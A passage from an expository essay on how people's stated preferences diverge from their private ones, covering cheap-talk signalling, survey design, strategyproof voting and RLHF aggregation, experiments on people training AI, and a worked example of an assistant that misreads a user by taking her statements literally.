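| "Medium" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.47) | 0.30 |
| "Large" | 7/15 to 1 | 0.73 |

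The council builds the middle of each range because that is its best guess. Suppose that $t$ is 0.1, so the secretary wants 0.15. "Small" would get her a field 0.08 too small, and "medium" one 0.15 too big. She would like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "medium" would miss her target by more than saying "small", so she tells the truth.

The ranges get wider because her preference is biased upwards. At the boundary between two messages, she must be indifferent between them, so the size she wants, which is 0.05 above the boundary, must lie halfway between the two fields. If the two ranges had equal widths, the halfway point would fall on the boundary. To raise it by 0.05, the upper range has to be 0.2 wider than the lower one. With three ranges, the second and third are 0.2 and 0.4 wider than the first, which takes up 0.6 of the scale. The remaining 0.4, split three ways, gives the first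 range its width of 2/15. Four ranges would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 for these differences, which is more than the whole scale.

In general, each range must be wider than the last by four times the difference between what the two sides want. When that difference is small, the ranges can stay narrow and more of them fit. A difference of 0.01 allows seven messages, a difference of 0.1 allows two, and at 0.25 or above the council learns nothing.

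With three messages, the council's mean squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.016. The secretary would do better if she were unable to lie. Being free to exaggerate doesn't get her a bigger field, on average, than the council would have built anyway, and the imprecision hurts her too.

Three is also only the maximum. If the council expects her statements to be uninformative, it will ignore them, and she then has no reason to choose them carefully. If lying carried a penalty, she could probably convey somewhat more.

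A listener who follows the three-message pattern learns no more from a precise request than from a vague one. If the secretary asks for 0.62 of the site, the council should interpret the request only as "large".

### When the question makes truth the best reply

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions*, study surveys that ask what people would pay for things such as cleaner rivers. They call a question *consequential* if respondents think their answers might affect what happens and care about the result. When a question is not consequential, every answer serves a respondent equally well, so economic theory doesn't predict which one she will give. Telling people that a survey is purely hypothetical therefore gives them no reason to be truthful, even though it removes a reason to lie.

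The best reply to a consequential question depends on the question's format. Suppose the park would add $30 to everyone's tax and is worth $20 to one resident and $40 to another.

| Question | Best reply if the park is worth $20 | Best reply if it is worth $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the council build the park and add $30 to everyone's tax? | No | Yes |
| Would you give $30 if the council launched an appeal? | Yes | Yes |
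| What is the most you would pay in tax for the park? | $0 | The highest figure the council would believe |

Only the first question gives both residents a reason to tell the truth. The price is fixed, so an answer affects only whether the park goes ahead, and a resident who answers falsely makes the outcome she doesn't want more likely. With the second question, a "yes" makes the appeal more likely but commits nobody to giving. When the appeal arrives, the resident has a reason to give less than the park is worth to her, because she may hope that others will pay. For the third question, suppose that the council will build the park if the average answer exceeds $30, and that the tax will be $30 whatever any one person says. Each resident then does best by moving the average as far as she can towards the outcome she prefers. If she thought her own tax would rise with her answer, she would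 instead understate what the park is worth to her.

The yes-or-no question works only if the council can make everyone pay, more "yes" answers make the park more likely, and residents believe the stated price. A follow-up question can weaken that belief. A resident who says no to $30 and is then asked about $20 learns that the price may change, and so has a reason to keep saying no in the hope of a lower one. Concern for reputation can also distort answers, even when the question is perfectly designed.

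Offering more than two options creates a further problem, because some people then have a reason not to name their favourite. If the council offers three designs and will build the most popular, a resident whose favourite has no chance does better to name the front-runner she prefers.

### Three people, one decision

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misstating her preferences, whatever the others say. Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if people may hold any ranking of the options, and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person's first choice always wins. The theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each person and pick one winner without using chance.

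Relaxing a condition can make strategyproof rules possible. With two options, majority voting is strategyproof. Building a park of the median size residents ask for is also strategyproof if everyone has an ideal size and likes a park less the further it is from that ideal. If a rule may use chance, drawing one person at random and following her ranking is strategyproof too.

Systems that learn from many people's preferences have the same problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review, describes research showing that common methods of training on people's comparisons act as an implicit *Borda count*. In a Borda count over four options, each person gives 3 points to her first choice, 2 to her second, 1 to her third and none to her last.

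Suppose three housemates share an assistant that orders dinner this way. Dana ranks the options pizza, curry, sushi, salad. Eli ranks them curry, pizza, sushi, salad. Farah ranks them sushi, curry, pizza, salad.

| Option | Everyone truthful | Only Dana misstates | All three misstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 6 | **6** | 4 |
| Curry | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| Sushi | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Salad | 0 | 2 | **6** |

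If everyone is truthful, the assistant orders curry. If Dana instead reports pizza, salad, sushi, curry, she gets pizza. She still ranks her true favorite first but moves its main rival to the bottom. Eli and Farah can do the same. If Eli also reports curry, salad, sushi, pizza and Farah reports sushi, salad, pizza, curry, the assistant orders salad, which all three like least.

### Letting people's own actions vouch for them

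One response is to learn from behaviour that people could fake only at a loss to themselves. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to help a person whose reward function it doesn't know. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended this to *multi-principal assistance games*, in which the robot helps several people with different preferences. In the version they analyze, each person first acts on her own behalf while the robot watches. The robot then acts to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards.

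Suppose Dana chooses her own lunches from Monday to Thursday, and the assistant learns from them before it orders Friday's dinner. To convince it that she hates curry, she would have to avoid curry at those lunches. If this makes each lunch worse by 1 unit and getting pizza on Friday is worth 2, misleading the assistant for four days loses her 4 units and gains her 2. She would have a reason to mislead it if a single lunch were enough to convince it, because she would then lose only 1 unit.

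Fickinger and colleagues found that when people obtain a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions, acting on their true preferences is their best strategy, whatever the others do. The approach avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because the robot learns from actions that have direct consequences, instead of from rankings that people can misreport without directly losing anything. It helps less with a system whose users mostly type ratings, since a false rating doesn't directly reduce the user's own rewards.

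### What truthfulness costs in quality

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting language models to people's wishes. Labellers compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the model to score well on it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining different labellers' preferences give labellers an incentive to misreport them.

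In one example, two labellers each care about a different feature of a response, say warmth and brevity. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on brevity. If both labellers are truthful, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system learns to give A. But the labeller who cares only about warmth can pretend to dislike brevity as much as she likes warmth. A's apparent total then drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the system switches to B. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

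Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a much more damaging case, in which one labeller among many drives the true total almost to zero. She claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, including her, because it comes with the response she wants.

Requiring a method to be strategyproof also limits how well it can perform. Using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the researchers prove that with $k$ labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable total, however much data it has. Suppose nine labellers value response X at 1 and response Y at almost nothing, while a tenth values Y at 1 and X at just under 1. Giving X produces a total of nearly 10. A system that always follows the tenth labeller's preference gives Y, for a total of about 1.

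They then propose a method that does better under an extra assumption. It estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature and uses the median weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. If three labellers give brevity weights of −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2. If the first labeller claims −100 instead, the median stays at 2, but the average drops from 1.3 to −31.7. A small incentive to misreport remains because the system has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The proven limit on this incentive halves when each labeller makes four times as many comparisons.

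The extra assumption is that the system can adjust every feature independently, for example by being briefer without being less warm, but many real features trade off against each other. The result on quality also assumes that the median weight is close to the average when there are many labellers. That is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if a small group cares far more than everyone else, because the median does not reflect how strongly that group feels.

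Strength of feeling is also what people have most reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes RLHF with labellers who choose by the softmax rule, so a labeller who slightly prefers a response picks it only slightly more than half the time. Suppose one labeller picks response A 60% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time. A model trained on this one question will give A half the time. If the first labeller always picks A, the model will give it 70% of the time. Under the paper's assumptions, claiming a stronger preference always helps the labeller, so whatever she reports, a more extreme report would serve her better.

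The incentive disappears if the system uses only which response each person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that settling each question by a separate vote is strategyproof, for much the same reason as the yes-or-no question about the park. This result doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because their model treats a person's overall satisfaction as a sum over questions, which rules out many of the rankings that the theorem allows. One such voting rule follows a randomly chosen labeller on each question, and in most cases a single model can reproduce the rule's average results by varying its answers in the right proportions.

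These rules, too, can lose a lot of value. If nine people each gain 1 from a response and a tenth loses 20, a majority vote picks the response even though the total is −11. In the worst case, rules that follow a random labeller can fall arbitrarily far short of the best total. The researchers also used real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses to estimate the loss. In these data, following a random labeller lost only a limited fraction of the achievable total, because no small group with strong preferences opposed a majority with weak ones. In the language-model data, which came from 2,387 people, some people still ended up worse off than if the system had answered at random. These estimates assume the recorded choices are honest, so they measure the value lost to strategyproofness but not how often people misreport.

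### People who change their behaviour to train a machine

Experiments suggest that people act differently when they know a machine is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Some read that their responses would train an AI. Participants received 5% of their share from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

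In the first experiment, which recruited 217 people, the training group expected to meet the AI in a later session. They accepted fewer unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group. They could have done this to get better offers later, so a second experiment with 339 recruits added a group who were told that only other people would meet the AI they trained. The differences in the table are in standard deviations and are approximate, calculated from the reported test statistics and group sizes.

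| Who would meet the AI | Training group | Control group | Reduction in acceptance of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

The two training groups in the second experiment did not differ significantly, so hope of personal gain can't explain the whole effect. Treiman and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have expected others to return the favour, and that higher stakes might weaken the effect.

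Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same shift towards fairness across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. They also invited people back and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time, but those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. The researchers interpret this as a habit, though a wish to stay consistent with earlier choices could produce the same behaviour.

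The researchers did not ask participants why they refused. Kool cautions in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis article about the study, that people may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour. The mention of training may just have brought out their usual dislike of unfair offers.

In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested how much people deliberate. In its three experiments, the AI would learn to *respond* to proposals that participants or others would make later. Participants who wanted to earn as much as possible therefore had two reasons to accept low offers, because they would keep the money and would also train an AI to accept their own low offers later. Those who were training the AI still rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they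 relied more on intuition than on calculation. The result is clearer evidence against calculated self-interest than against deliberation in general, since someone could also decide after careful thought to teach an AI to reject unfair offers.

These participants were making choices, not stating preferences. Statements may shift more than these choices did, because refusing an offer costs money while telling an assistant "I'd never accept less than $4" is free, but the experiments don't test that. The participants may also have wanted to teach the AI rather than deceive it. If a woman turns down $3 to show an AI what a fair proposal looks like, her refusal is good evidence of what she considers fair, but using it to predict what she would accept when no AI is learning will overestimate how often she refuses. Because the changed behaviour persisted, developers can't count on recovering her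 original behaviour just by telling her that the training is over.

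## How far stated and private preferences differ in experiments

Researchers can't observe private preferences directly, so they compare preference statements with stand-ins, such as what people pay when the money is real, what official records show they did, or what they say when their answers can't be traced to them. These stand-ins are imperfect. A gap between what someone says she wants and what she does want also doesn't show why she misstated it, since she may be misleading the listener or may not know what she wants.

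### What people say they would pay

Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay *hypothetical bias*. In a typical experiment, researchers ask one group how much they would pay for something and have another group pay for it with real money. In meta-analyses, the stated amounts have averaged two to three times the amounts paid. People tend to overstate less for things they would own themselves than for public goods such as a nature reserve.

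A few extreme results can produce averages like these. If stated amounts in four experiments are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 8.4 times the real ones, the average is 3, although the gap is small in three of the four. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any one survey.

Real payments are also an imperfect standard. Someone who pays $4 for a box of chocolates presumably values it at $4 or more. But a resident who truthfully says a park is worth $40 to her may give only $10 to an appeal and count on her neighbours for the rest. An experiment would then record a fourfold exaggeration. This may be one reason the gap is wider for public goods.

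The basic comparison can't distinguish people who mislead from people who don't know what they would pay. A person may overstate the amount to look generous or to get the reserve built, or she may fail to imagine how parting with the money will feel. The methods that reduce the bias give some clues. Penn and Hu (2018) analyzed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* and found that helpful methods included telling respondents that their answers might affect a decision and asking them afterwards how certain they were. If uncertain respondents account for part of the gap, then some of it probably comes from not knowing, though a person who said "yes" to look generous may feel uncertain too.

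Researchers also try warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) found that these warnings, known as "cheap talk", lower stated values by about 20% on average. Someone who says $30 but would pay $10 would still say $24 after a 20% cut. The warnings worked better when researchers also reminded people of their budget or of other things they could buy, which suggests that some respondents had not considered other uses for the money.

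### Sensitive questions

For many sensitive opinions, researchers have no equivalent of a real payment to check answers against. They often compare direct answers with a *list experiment*, which asks people only how many items on a list they agree with. This shows how common an opinion is but not who holds it. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor 2020) gathered 264 list experiments, conducted over three decades, in which the original researchers had expected misreporting. The gap below is the percentage who gave an answer when asked directly minus the percentage implied by the list experiments.

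| Topic | Expected misreporting | Average gap in points (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Overstated | +14 (7 to 21) | 21 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Understated | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Having voted | Overstated | +7 (−1 to 14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 (−2 to 9) | 9 |
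| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 (−7 to 4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | −1 (−8 to 6) | 16 |

Stated and private preferences differ most where honesty is most dangerous. Blair and colleagues argue that respondents misreport in this way only if they have some audience in mind and think that it could learn their answer, that it prefers a particular answer, and that they would suffer for giving a different one. A citizen who suspects that the police will read the survey meets all four conditions.

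The gap for prejudice was near zero, which surprised the researchers. Respondents may simply have held the views they reported, or the list format may not have made them feel safe enough to admit to others. Misreports can also cancel out, because some people hide a prejudice while others, in different company, claim one they don't have. Suppose that 300 people in a sample of 1,000 are prejudiced, that 60 of them deny it, and that 60 of the others falsely claim to be prejudiced. Direct questions will then find the right total of 300, although 120 individual answers are false. A gap near zero is therefore better evidence that direct answers are accurate for a population than that they are accurate for any one person. Errors also offset each other across questions in a 1994 American survey, where direct answers understated prejudice by about 10 points on policy questions and overstated it by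 about 10 on personal ones, such as one about a black family moving in next door.

List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question comes closer to the truth unless misreporting exceeds 5.6 points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. By this reasoning, 98 of the 264 experiments were probably less accurate than a direct question would have been. Blair and colleagues therefore claim only to rule out average misreporting of 10 to 15 points in most cases. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026), a review of more recent experiments in Western countries, found that list experiments reduced misreporting in 52% of cases. The reviewers counted a reduction only when the difference was statistically significant, so the other 48% includes experiments that were too small to detect one.

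### Checking answers against records

In a list experiment, researchers check survey answers against other survey answers. For *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) instead looked for studies that compared what each person said with an outside record of what that person did. In Uganda, 85% of the businesses that had evaded tax denied it. Surveys of Norwegian voters over five decades agreed with the official register 96% of the time.

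The direction of the errors is some evidence of motive. People often deny disreputable things they have done, but few confess to things they haven't done. Forgetting could also produce that pattern, since people forget what they did more easily than they invent what they didn't do. But forgetting alone would not explain why the pattern reverses for respectable behaviour, where people claim acts they never performed more often than they deny real ones.

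It is harder to say how much of the error comes from motive. Blair and colleagues attribute most false claims of having voted to poor memory. But comparisons with records have found overstatements of 10 to 15 points, and the interval for their list-experiment gap runs from about zero to 14, so motive could account for almost none of the overstatement or nearly all of it. An experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections tested one motive by randomly assigning people to a telephone or web survey. On the telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. Talking to an interviewer may therefore explain about a third of the false claims made by telephone. The rest could come from memory, from doubts about anonymity, or from a wish to think well of oneself, which privacy would not remove.

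Checks against individual records also raise doubts about list experiments. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that made such a check, and in both the list experiment was less accurate than a direct question. In the Ugandan study, about 18% of the businesses that reported tax evasion under the list method had not evaded tax, compared with 5% under direct questioning. The researchers blamed the complexity of the task. If confused respondents inflate the list estimate, it can exceed the direct estimate even when everyone who answered directly told the truth.

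These checks cover only behaviour, because no register records what people want. People may misreport their opinions about a regime or a neighbour more or less often than they misreport tax evasion.

### Support that others underestimate

People can also misjudge what others privately want. In an experiment with young married men in Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that a large majority privately supported women working outside the home, but that the men underestimated their peers' support. Husbands there usually had the final say over whether their wives worked.

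The Saudi team took the men's private answers as their true views, but the men could have shaded those answers to please the researchers. Bursztyn and colleagues report in the *Atlas* that the team checked for this by asking some participants how many others "would say" that they agreed and the rest how many "would truly agree". The two sets of guesses differed little, so participants apparently did not expect others to disguise their views in the survey.

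The men were wrong about other people's opinions. Those who were told the true level of support became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Because the information was randomly assigned, this change shows that the mistaken belief had kept some men from signing their wives up. The experiment does not show how much the men misrepresented their views in public, since it did not compare public and private answers from the same people. A man who never discussed the subject would have contributed to the misperception without saying anything false.

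### Partisan answers and payment for accuracy

Democrats and Republicans in the United States often disagree about matters of record, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock and colleagues, 2015) and *You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reported experiments that offered people small payments for correct answers. In both, payment narrowed the gap between the parties. The gap narrowed further when Bullock and colleagues also paid people for admitting they didn't know.

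One interpretation is that unpaid respondents were cheering for their party. They knew the right answer, or knew that they didn't know it, but chose the answer that flattered their party because doing so lost them no money. With payment, cheering could lose them money, so they did less of it.

A respondent could also be sincere. Suppose she doesn't know what happened to unemployment but reasons that a president from her party would have managed the economy well. She then believes the answer that favors her party, if only weakly. If she is offered a dollar for a correct answer, she may think harder, remember unwelcome news and change her mind, or she may try to guess which answer the researchers count as correct. In either case the gap narrows, even though she never said anything she disbelieved.

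Paying respondents for "don't know" as well as for correct answers shows how confident they are. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 60 cents, a respondent who cares only about money should admit ignorance whenever she thinks her chance of being right is below 60%. Many people who give partisan answers are evidently less confident than they seem. But this doesn't show whether an unsure respondent who gave the partisan answer when unpaid was cheering or making her best guess. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a belief, since an answer that a person would abandon for a dollar might be a pretence or a weakly held opinion.

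These experiments concern facts, and their method doesn't carry over to preferences because researchers can't pay for the correct answer to "What do you want?" *How We Do Things with Surveys* gives the example of a respondent who believes that politicians should accept election results but says otherwise to show solidarity with her party. Another respondent may sincerely want her candidate to contest a defeat because she expects the other side would do the same. Both give the same answer, but only the second is stating her actual preference.

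### Misjudging one's own reasons

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied when people want an AI system to draft an email for them. Unlike the people in the cases so far, who were suspected of hiding something, the participants had little obvious reason to do so. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of imaginary emails and chose the one in each pair they would rather have help with. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four features by how much each had mattered to them.

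Urgency came first in the rankings but had almost no correlation with which emails people chose. Effort had a correlation of 0.6 with those choices. Lai and colleagues then tested three simple rules for predicting the 750 choices.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
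| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The paper concludes that relying on what users say "actively misleads" designers, which is a strong claim for such small differences. The rule based on rankings got about 433 choices right, equal weights about 442, and the rule based on behaviour about 460. The behavioural weights also had an advantage, because the researchers derived them from the same choices they were used to predict. And the weights taken from the rankings exaggerate the differences participants reported. Urgency and effort were nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 (1 is most important), but the rule gave urgency a third more weight.

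Urgency might also matter without having an average effect. Participants wanted help with urgent emails more when the request was routine than when it was new. If urgency makes people more eager to delegate a routine reply and more careful with a new one, the two effects could cancel out, and a participant who said urgency mattered would be right. The study was too small to establish this, since the correlations are based on only 16 emails.

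The choices were hypothetical. Nobody received a draft, had a deadline or sent anything, so the study compares one kind of statement with another. People facing a real deadline might care about urgency after all.

Lai and colleagues suggest that urgency sounds more professional than a wish to avoid effort, and that urgent emails are easier to remember. They did not vary who would see the answers, so the first explanation, social desirability, is only a conjecture. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after each choice but in 66% of their comments at the end, which fits the memory explanation. The same gap could appear if participants wanted to look professional mainly when summing up. On this evidence, poor self-knowledge seems more likely than deception, but the design can't rule out either.

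### Describing oneself to an AI

Randomly assigning the audience gives better evidence of a motive. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) told some participants that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. Across 12 studies with a total of 13,342 participants, people described themselves as more analytical and less guided by intuition when they expected an AI.

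In one study, a group described how they approached tasks with no mention of assessment, and the researchers treated their answers as an approximation of the truth. This group averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People adjusted their self-descriptions for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. The shift for the AI was 0.45 standard deviations. Braghieri found a shift of 0.13 standard deviations when students expected others to see their political opinions, though the two experiments measured very different things.

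In another study, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, to gain entry to a pool of paid research participants. A balanced ranking gives the analytical attributes a total of 18 points, and a lower total means that participants presented themselves as more analytical. The median total was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an AI assessor.

The researchers also tested why people adjusted their answers. They suspected the reason was a popular belief that AI values logic over feeling, so they asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor. When participants read that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision, their answers fell between those given for an AI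 and those given for a human. People were evidently adjusting their answers to what they thought the assessor wanted.

People were assigned to assessors at random, so they should know themselves equally well on average across the groups, and a lack of self-knowledge can't explain the difference. But the difference does not show that anyone lied. A person who is both analytical and intuitive can truthfully emphasize either trait, and someone who expects an AI assessor may really intend to approach the task more analytically. People in the group without an assessor may also have flattered themselves.

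Small shifts could still affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 on the seven-point scale, 27% of participants would qualify with an AI assessor but not with a human one. That figure probably overstates the assessor's influence, because some people would move above 6 on a second attempt even with the same assessor. The studies also used written self-descriptions, and people may respond differently in interviews. Goergen and colleagues cite experiments by Suen and Hung in which AI involvement in job interviews increased or decreased faking, depending on how the system looked and whether a human took part.

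### The gaps side by side

The units differ, so the sizes of these gaps can't be ranked against each other.

| Setting | Compared with | Gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people would pay | Real payments | Stated amounts two to three times higher on average | Poor prediction and a wish to look generous or influence the outcome; free-riding can inflate the gap |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | List experiments | 14 points higher when asked directly | Fear of punishment |
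| Racial, religious and sexual-orientation prejudice | List experiments | Near zero on average | Candour, too little cover from the list, or opposite misreports that cancel |
| Tax evasion by Ugandan businesses | Outside records | 85% of evaders denied it | Fear of penalties and concern for image |
| Women's work in Saudi Arabia | Men's private answers | Most men underestimated other men's support | Not knowing what others think |
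| Partisan questions of fact | Answers given for payment | Smaller difference between parties when paid | Cheering and sincere guessing, in unknown proportions |
| When to offer help with email | Hypothetical choices | 57.7% of choices predicted from stated priorities, 61.3% from behaviour | Probably poor self-knowledge |
| Self-description to an AI assessor | Self-description with no assessor | 0.43 points more analytical on a seven-point scale | Beliefs about what the AI rewards |

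## What goes wrong when a learner takes statements literally

A host who takes a polite guest's "no" literally underestimates his appetite. If he keeps refusing politely at later dinners, she can become more confident in her estimate instead of correcting it.

### Why more statements may not help

A guest always wants seconds but, out of politeness, says "no" six times in ten. His host, trying to work out whether he generally wants seconds, believes that people who want more say "no" 5% of the time and that people who have had enough say it 95% of the time. She therefore treats each "no" as 19 times as likely to come from someone who has had enough, and each "yes" as equally strong evidence that he wants more. Over ten dinners, he says "no" six times and "yes" four times. The four "yes" answers cancel four of the "no" answers, and the remaining two give odds of 19 × 19 = 361 to 1 that he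 doesn't want seconds.

A host who knew how polite her guest was would count each "yes" as eight to one evidence that he wants more, and each "no" as only about 1.6 to one evidence that he doesn't. From the same ten answers, she would get odds of about 260 to 1 that he wants seconds. Both hosts apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet they reach opposite conclusions with similar confidence. Over a long run of dinners, the literal host's odds that he doesn't want seconds grow by a factor of about 1.8 per dinner.

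Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general result about where such a learner ends up. If none of its hypotheses matches the real source of the data, then under certain conditions its probability concentrates on the hypothesis that comes closest. For preference statements, that is the preference

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_u P_{\text{true}}(u)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{true}}(u)}{P_{\text{literal}}(u \mid \theta)}$$

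where $P_{\text{true}}(u)$ is how often the speaker really makes statement $u$, and $P_{\text{literal}}(u \mid \theta)$ is how often the learner expects it from someone with preference $\theta$. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits. In bits, it is 0.80 for "doesn't want seconds" and 1.65 for "wants seconds". Neither fits well, but the false one fits better. If the guest had said "no" less than half the time, the true hypothesis would have fitted better, and the literal host would have reached the right answer with the wrong speaker model.

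The host could notice that something is wrong, because her favoured hypothesis predicts a "yes" at one dinner in twenty and she hears one at four dinners in ten. But Bayes' rule only compares her hypotheses with each other, so applying it won't show her that they all fit badly. Her confidence won't show her this either. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, explains that the spread of a learner's probabilities matches the real uncertainty of its estimate when the model is correct and there is enough data, but may not when the model is misspecified.

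Similar problems arise when machines learn from actions. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person's choices were biased with learners that assumed softmax choice for everyone. When the learner knew the bias, some biases hindered it and others helped, but these effects were much smaller than the harm from assuming the wrong model of the person. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both will conclude that she values them about equally.

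A speaker model does not have to be perfect, though. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they construct the biases for that purpose. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on the reward error.

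### An assistant with a memory

Suppose Nadia has an AI assistant that keeps notes on her preferences and prepares a news digest each morning. One Sunday evening, after an hour of reading celebrity gossip, she tells it, "I want to read more serious news." The assistant stores "prefers serious news". The note leaves out the occasion and the word "more", and it records a wish about her habits as a fact about her tastes.

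Monday's digest contains only parliament and central banks. Nadia skims it, types "Thanks, that's great!" and reads the football results on another site that the assistant can't see. The assistant assumes that satisfied users thank it 90% of the time and dissatisfied ones 30%, so each "thanks" triples its odds that she likes the digest. In fact, she thanks it 90% of the time when she is pleased and 80% when she isn't, so each "thanks" should raise the odds by only an eighth. Starting from even odds, the assistant reaches 59,049 to 1 after ten thanks in a row, when the correct odds are about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 0.76.

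She also can't correct the note through what she reads, because the digest contains no football for her to click on. She opens a few articles about central banks because there is nothing else to open, and the assistant counts those clicks as further support for the note.

In March, an assistant offers a user a newspaper subscription for $12 a month. She would pay up to $9, but she says "I won't pay more than $5" because she hopes for a discount. The assistant records $5 as her limit, so it doesn't tell her when an $8 offer appears in April.

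The assistant mistook an ideal for a current want, courtesy for approval, and a bargaining position for a limit. Nadia sincerely wanted to read serious news, but she could repeat that wish every January and it might never predict what she reads at breakfast. Her thanks were weak evidence of whether she approved. Her stated maximum of $5 was informative, but mainly as a minimum, because someone who names a maximum while bargaining will probably pay at least that much. Discounting everything she says by the same amount would therefore not fix all three errors. The errors can also reinforce each other, as when the first put a misleading note into the assistant's memory and the second kept it there.

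*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) addresses the danger of storing such notes too soon. A system that extracts a wrong requirement from a user's words can permanently rule out good options. The paper's method, TRACE, generates options that satisfy each extracted requirement and adopts the requirement only if the user's feedback doesn't contradict it over repeated tests. In a film recommendation task with a limit of 20 evaluated outputs, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for methods that relied on prompting. But the tests work only if users object to wrong guesses. Nadia thanks the assistant for digests she doesn't want, so the misleading note would probably pass.

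### Who is misread most

A literal learner makes larger errors about people under more pressure to conform. In Braghieri's campus experiment, for instance, independents and Republicans shifted their public answers more than Democrats did.

A hypothetical warehouse asks its staff whether they like a new shift rota. It has equal numbers of permanent staff and agency workers, and can dismiss the agency workers at a week's notice. Half of each group likes the rota, and everyone who likes it says so. Among those who dislike it, 10% of the permanent staff and 50% of the agency workers say they like it.

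| | Permanent staff | Agency workers |
|---|---|---|
| Like the rota | 50% | 50% |
| Say they like it | 55% | 75% |
| Share of those saying so who dislike it | 9% | 33% |
| Estimate after subtracting the average overstatement | 40% | 60% |

A literal learner concludes that the agency workers are much happier with the rota. If management then gives the unpopular shifts to whichever group complains less, the people least able to object will get them. Subtracting the average 15-point overstatement corrects the total for the warehouse but leaves the false 20-point gap between the groups.

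### When taking people literally is the safer mistake

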